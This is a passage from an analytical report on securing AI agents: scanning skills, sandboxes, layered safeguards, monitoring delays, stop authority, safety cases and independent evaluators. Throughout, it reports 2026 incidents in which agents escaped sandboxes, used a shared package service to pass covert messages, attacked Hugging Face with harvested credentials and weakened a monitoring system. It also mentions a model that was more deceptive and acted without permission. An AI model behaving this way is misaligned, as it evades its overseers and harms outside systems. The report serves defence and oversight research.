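A clean scan also has limited predictive value, because it describes a component at the time of the scan and the component can become dangerous later. Mondoo's *Know what an AI agent skill does before it touches your systems*, which promotes the company's own scanner, calls a registry's scan at publication "a floor, not a ceiling".

The invented skill receipt-reader, which copies amounts from receipts into a spreadsheet, may update itself. A company that approved version 1.0 may then soon be running version 1.2, which nobody there has examined. Even if its files stay the same, the skill may fetch its instructions from a web page at every run, so whoever controls the page can change what the agent does. An MCP server that runs on its supplier's computers poses a similar problem, because the supplier can replace the code without sending the user a new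 file.

A component can also be harmful only when combined with another. Receipt-reader opens private documents, and a second skill might post text to a public website. Each works as described, but an agent with both could publish the company's receipts, either by mistake or because of a planted instruction.

Pinning protects against unexpected updates. The company installs one exact version and rejects any files whose hash differs from the scanned package's. But pinning also delays fixes, so a company that pinned version 1.0 would keep the flawed PDF library until somebody approved version 1.1. The hash covers only the files, so it will still match after the author changes the web page or the supplier changes the remote server.

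Rescanning can find faults in a new version and newly reported flaws in an old one. With a daily scan, a harmful change could go undetected for up to 24 hours, or longer if the scanner misses it. Scanning a web page that supplies instructions is less reliable, because the page may change after the scan but before the agent reads it.

Combinations are harder to cover because there are so many. Thirty components form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a registry's operators don't know which of them a given user will install together. A company can check the set it gives an agent, but it has to repeat the check whenever it adds a component, since a thirty-first component would create 30 new pairs.

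Checks at run time avoid some of these problems because they apply to what the component or agent does, no matter how recently someone changed it. If the sandbox lets the receipt-reader skill contact only the exchange-rate service, the skill can't fetch instructions from anywhere else. An action gate could also stop the agent from posting a receipt to a public website.

These checks also have limits. An allowlist doesn't help if the changed instructions come from a permitted site, and a gate will miss some harmful actions. A sandbox can't restrict a component that runs outside it, as locally installed MCP servers do in Claude Cowork.

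## Do the safeguards add up when combined?

A run-time check can catch what an earlier scan missed, and a sandbox can limit the damage when both fail. Developers therefore use several safeguards at once, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. The added protection depends on how often the safeguards miss the same things.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that two safeguards each miss 10% of harmful actions. If their misses are independent, the second misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the second misses half of what gets past the first, together they miss 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the counts would be:

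| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| First safeguard misses | 100 | 100 |
| Second safeguard misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 50 |

Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both columns, so a firm can't find the combined miss rate by multiplying two published miss rates. It has to run both safeguards on the same harmful cases and count those that get past both. In 100 cases, it would expect about one such case if the misses are independent and five if they overlap as in the table.

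Adding safeguards helps little if one fault can defeat them all. Suppose such a fault defeats every safeguard in 2% of cases, and each safeguard independently misses 10% of the rest. Two safeguards together would miss about 3.0% of all cases, three would miss 2.1% and four would miss 2.0%. A firm that already has two would gain far more from fixing the shared fault than from buying a third.

False alarms combine too. Suppose two safeguards work independently, and each catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones. If either can block an action, the pair will block 99% of harmful actions and about 2% of harmless ones. Requiring both to agree cuts false alarms to 0.01%, but the pair then catches only 81% of harmful actions.

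Safeguards that do different jobs are less likely to share a fault. Anthropic divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training mainly makes failures less likely, while a sandbox mainly limits the damage. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI recommended overlapping but independent controls to prevent, detect and limit intrusions.

### How safeguards fail together

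OpenAI's sandboxes in July were separate, but they all relied on one package service. On 9 July the network controls, a second layer, stopped an agent that had broken out of its sandbox, until it went through the package service.

A guard and an agent can also share a model. Claude Code's guard, for example, is a Claude model. If a gap in training leads the agent to treat a deletion as harmless, a guard with the same gap may do the same. A guard from another developer would probably share fewer of the agent's errors, but a firm can confirm this only by testing the two together.

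A shared scanner causes a different problem, because one miss affects all its users at once. ClawHub reduces this risk by using several scanners, but ClawScan turns their findings into one verdict. If ClawScan dismisses a correct warning, the other scanners don't protect anyone who relies on that verdict.

Agents can also weaken the safeguards. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's agents weakened an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet and was assessing whether its models have a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. A company whose agents maintain its monitoring software should therefore treat changes to that software as high-risk actions.

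Finally, people can switch off several layers together. The agents in the July tests ran without the filters, standing instructions and Auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. In later preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in Codex could cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company checked. These experiments revisited a known incident, so they may overstate how well the safeguards work. But they show that the July attack is poor evidence of how OpenAI's full set of safeguards performs.

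### Separate sandboxes, one group

Putting each agent in its own sandbox does not necessarily stop the agents from communicating. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used the package service, their only permitted route out, as a shared message board and began dividing up work. An agent that can write to a service can leave instructions there for any agent that can read from it.

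Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also cites evidence from OpenAI that models will relay self-replicating prompt injections, which are planted instructions that get each agent to spread them further. He notes that nobody has seen one outside a test.

An agent is more likely to escape if other agents can share what they find with it. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of finding a way out. Among 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds it is about 70%, and that agent can then tell all the others through a message board. On 10 July, for example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them where agents in later tests could use them.

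Messages can also outlast the agents that wrote them. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service and used it to regain administrator control. Shutting down the first agents would not have prevented this unless somebody had also cleared the storage.

The most direct remedy is to give each agent its own writable storage and make everything shared read-only. OpenAI withdrew the agents' shared credential in early July, but the rebuilt service still accepted some writes, and agents were exchanging messages again the day after the tests restarted. Full separation takes more storage and computing power, and it doesn't suit agents that are meant to work together.

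Such agents need a channel, and the receiving agent can treat whatever arrives through it as untrusted. The Next Web's *Why the next AI safety problem is the conversation between models* describes a design in which a virtual machine has one narrow exit and another agent inspects every outgoing message for instructions or hidden content. The designer, Mazuz, calls this putting "agents on the wire". Like other guard models, the inspecting agent may itself be influenced by a hostile message. It may also pass messages that look innocent, such as the first note in OpenAI's package service, which only asked other agents for a missing file.

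The third remedy is to monitor the group. A monitor that reads one run at a time may miss the connection between a harmless request in one run and an unexplained password in the next. OpenAI reports that, for sensitive work, the last automated stage of its monitoring now compares an agent's transcript with network logs and other records. According to its November account, the company also has teams of its strongest models try to contact agents they should be isolated from. This tests group isolation better than having one agent attack one sandbox.

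### From signal to stop

Monitoring prevents harm only if somebody, or some program, acts on the alert in time. The published timelines for four incidents in 2026 vary widely:

| Incident | First unsanctioned act to alert | Recognition | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of OpenAI's package service | 68 days (20 April to 27 June) | Staff traced the alert to the tests but saw no need to stop them | 8 days after the alert |
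| OpenAI's agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | 11 days (8 to 19 July) | 1 day after the alert | Began within about a day; last known copy of the model family shut down 10 days after the alert |
| AISI's July test | 3 days | Full extent found in a later review | About 1 hour after the alert |
| OpenAI's September training run | 15 minutes | Human review began 3 minutes after the alert | Training and evaluation of the most capable models halted for 11 days |

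Faster detection would have helped little in the first case, because an OpenAI team had seen the misuse a month before the automated alert and nobody acted on it.

The September figures are much better and come from a real incident, but they still leave an agent enough time to do a lot of damage. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checking its riskiest activity at least every 30 minutes. If a check comes 30 minutes after a harmful act, the notification takes another 30 minutes, and staff use their full 30 minutes to assess it, the agent can continue for 90 minutes. In July, the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling several groups of its servers, so a 90-minute response might have prevented most of that, but it would be too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database with one command.

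Detection tests usually don't account for these delays. A monitor that reads runs after they finish can achieve 100% recall without preventing anything. The 27 June alert was correct, so it would count as a success in such a test, even though the run continued.

To estimate how much harm monitoring prevents, a firm can multiply the share of harmful runs detected, the share of alerts that lead to a stop, and the share of the harm still to come when the stop takes effect. If these are 95%, 80% and 50% (invented figures), monitoring prevents 38% of the harm. Raising detection to 100% would increase that to 40%, while halving the harm done before the stop would increase it to 57%.

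### Who may stop an agent

Stopping can be fast once somebody gives the order, but in June the problem was that nobody did. OpenAI reports that its "Control Room" halts further output from a research workload within 35 seconds. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if an experiment's designers forgot to build an off switch.

OpenAI has since allowed on-call staff to end an experiment themselves and made pausing the default when they can't quickly rule out a false alarm. Its late-September guidelines also recommend that a high-priority alert automatically pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

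Automatic pauses are worthwhile when they cause little harm compared with what they might prevent. If only 2% of alarms are real, the average harm prevented by a justified pause must be more than 50 times the harm caused by a pause. Pausing a training run for two hours could easily meet that standard. Pausing an agent that controls factory equipment might not, because stopping it halfway through a task can itself be dangerous.

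It makes sense to require several people to agree before a risky run starts but let any one of them stop it. Mowshowitz, who has a newsletter on AI, writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI's guidelines call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and the technical staff so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

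Restarting needs the same care, because agents got out again within about a day of OpenAI's restart in July. The company's revised incident plan is to specify who may order a stop and who must approve a restart.

### Assembling a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. OpenAI's September guidelines are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. For a training run, the main claim might be that the run will not cause serious harm outside the laboratory. The evidence could then be set out like this:

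| Supporting claim | Evidence in OpenAI's guidelines | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to cheat or attack | Reviews of training tasks, penalties for exploiting test environments, alignment tests | The model behaves better because it recognises the tests |
| The model cannot get out if it tries | Repeated attacks by recent models on the sandbox and every service it can reach | A later version finds a flaw that the testers missed |
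| Staff or software will stop harmful behaviour in time | Live monitoring with high recall, automatic pauses, records that nobody can alter | The model hides its reasoning, or staff dismiss the alert |

The three claims support the main one strongly only if they don't all depend on the same assumption, so the case also has to cover how they might fail together. For instance, OpenAI uses its own models to attack its sandboxes. If a model holds back during those attacks, the sandbox will look stronger than it is. The evidence for containment therefore depends partly on the model's alignment.

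Evidence about combined safeguards is also harder to get. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less certain as a test expands from one model to a whole system and then to several agents.

Mowshowitz thinks following all of OpenAI's guidelines would be a great improvement, but still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries, among other things, that the guidelines rely on a list of risks, which could omit one that matters. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This rule is sensible because otherwise a developer with an excellent sandbox could overlook its model's repeated attempts to escape.

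A safety case, as Feakins and colleagues define it, also applies only to a stated setting. The September guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not use inside the company or by customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use and then to release.

### Walls or restraint

One view is that containment must never depend on an agent's good behaviour. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a developer should run reinforcement learning only if it can guarantee that this won't interfere with other people's systems. He considers any difficulty in guaranteeing this the developer's problem. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if it is limited and the developer pays for it, but not if the possible damage is unlimited.

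The opposing view is that no set of safeguards is enough without a well-aligned agent, because a useful agent needs access that it could misuse. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra gives this some support. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to act without permission, and OpenAI withheld it despite having monitors and sandboxes it could have used. The decision is not conclusive evidence, though, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as part of the normal course of business and said the model would not have been good for users.

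Both views can be right. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 tasks and the safeguards miss 5% of attempts. Harm then occurs once in 20,000 tasks. If a less aligned agent makes an attempt in 1 of every 20 tasks, harm occurs once in 400 tasks with the same safeguards. The second agent may cause harm even more often, because an agent trying to get past the safeguards will look for the cases they miss.

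Developers should therefore measure containment with an agent that is trying to escape. Evidence that an agent usually behaves well should not lower the estimated risk, but developers can use it to decide how much access to grant beyond the sandbox, where containment can no longer provide most of the protection.

### Who checks the developers

Developers design these safeguards, run the tests and write the safety cases, so outsiders have reason to want an independent check. In September 2026, Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four.

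Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. ITPro's summary of the four assignments does not mention testing the sandboxes, although containment failed in July.

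The access is narrower than many researchers expected. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

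These limits matter because an investigator could not have explained the missed warnings of May and June from a record of the models' behaviour. The investigator would have needed to find the employees who noticed the message board and learn why nobody escalated it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise.

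Control over publication also affects how much readers can learn from an audit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic says this doesn't describe all its discussions. It says evaluators it has worked with before control their own conclusions, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limited its work, which lets readers distinguish a clean result from an incomplete inspection.

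Financial ties can also compromise an evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

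The White House accord of September 2026 commits six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. OpenAI counts its embedded assessors towards that commitment. But the accord is voluntary, so a company can stop cooperating without breaking a law. In Illinois, state law would require audits from 2028.

Common standards would make different auditors' findings easier to compare. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. On 30 November, OpenAI also proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards, starting with reliable monitoring, before building more powerful systems (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one benchmark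 for setting thresholds. Perplexity can help show how capable a model is, but auditors would need other tests to establish whether a monitor can still follow what the model does.
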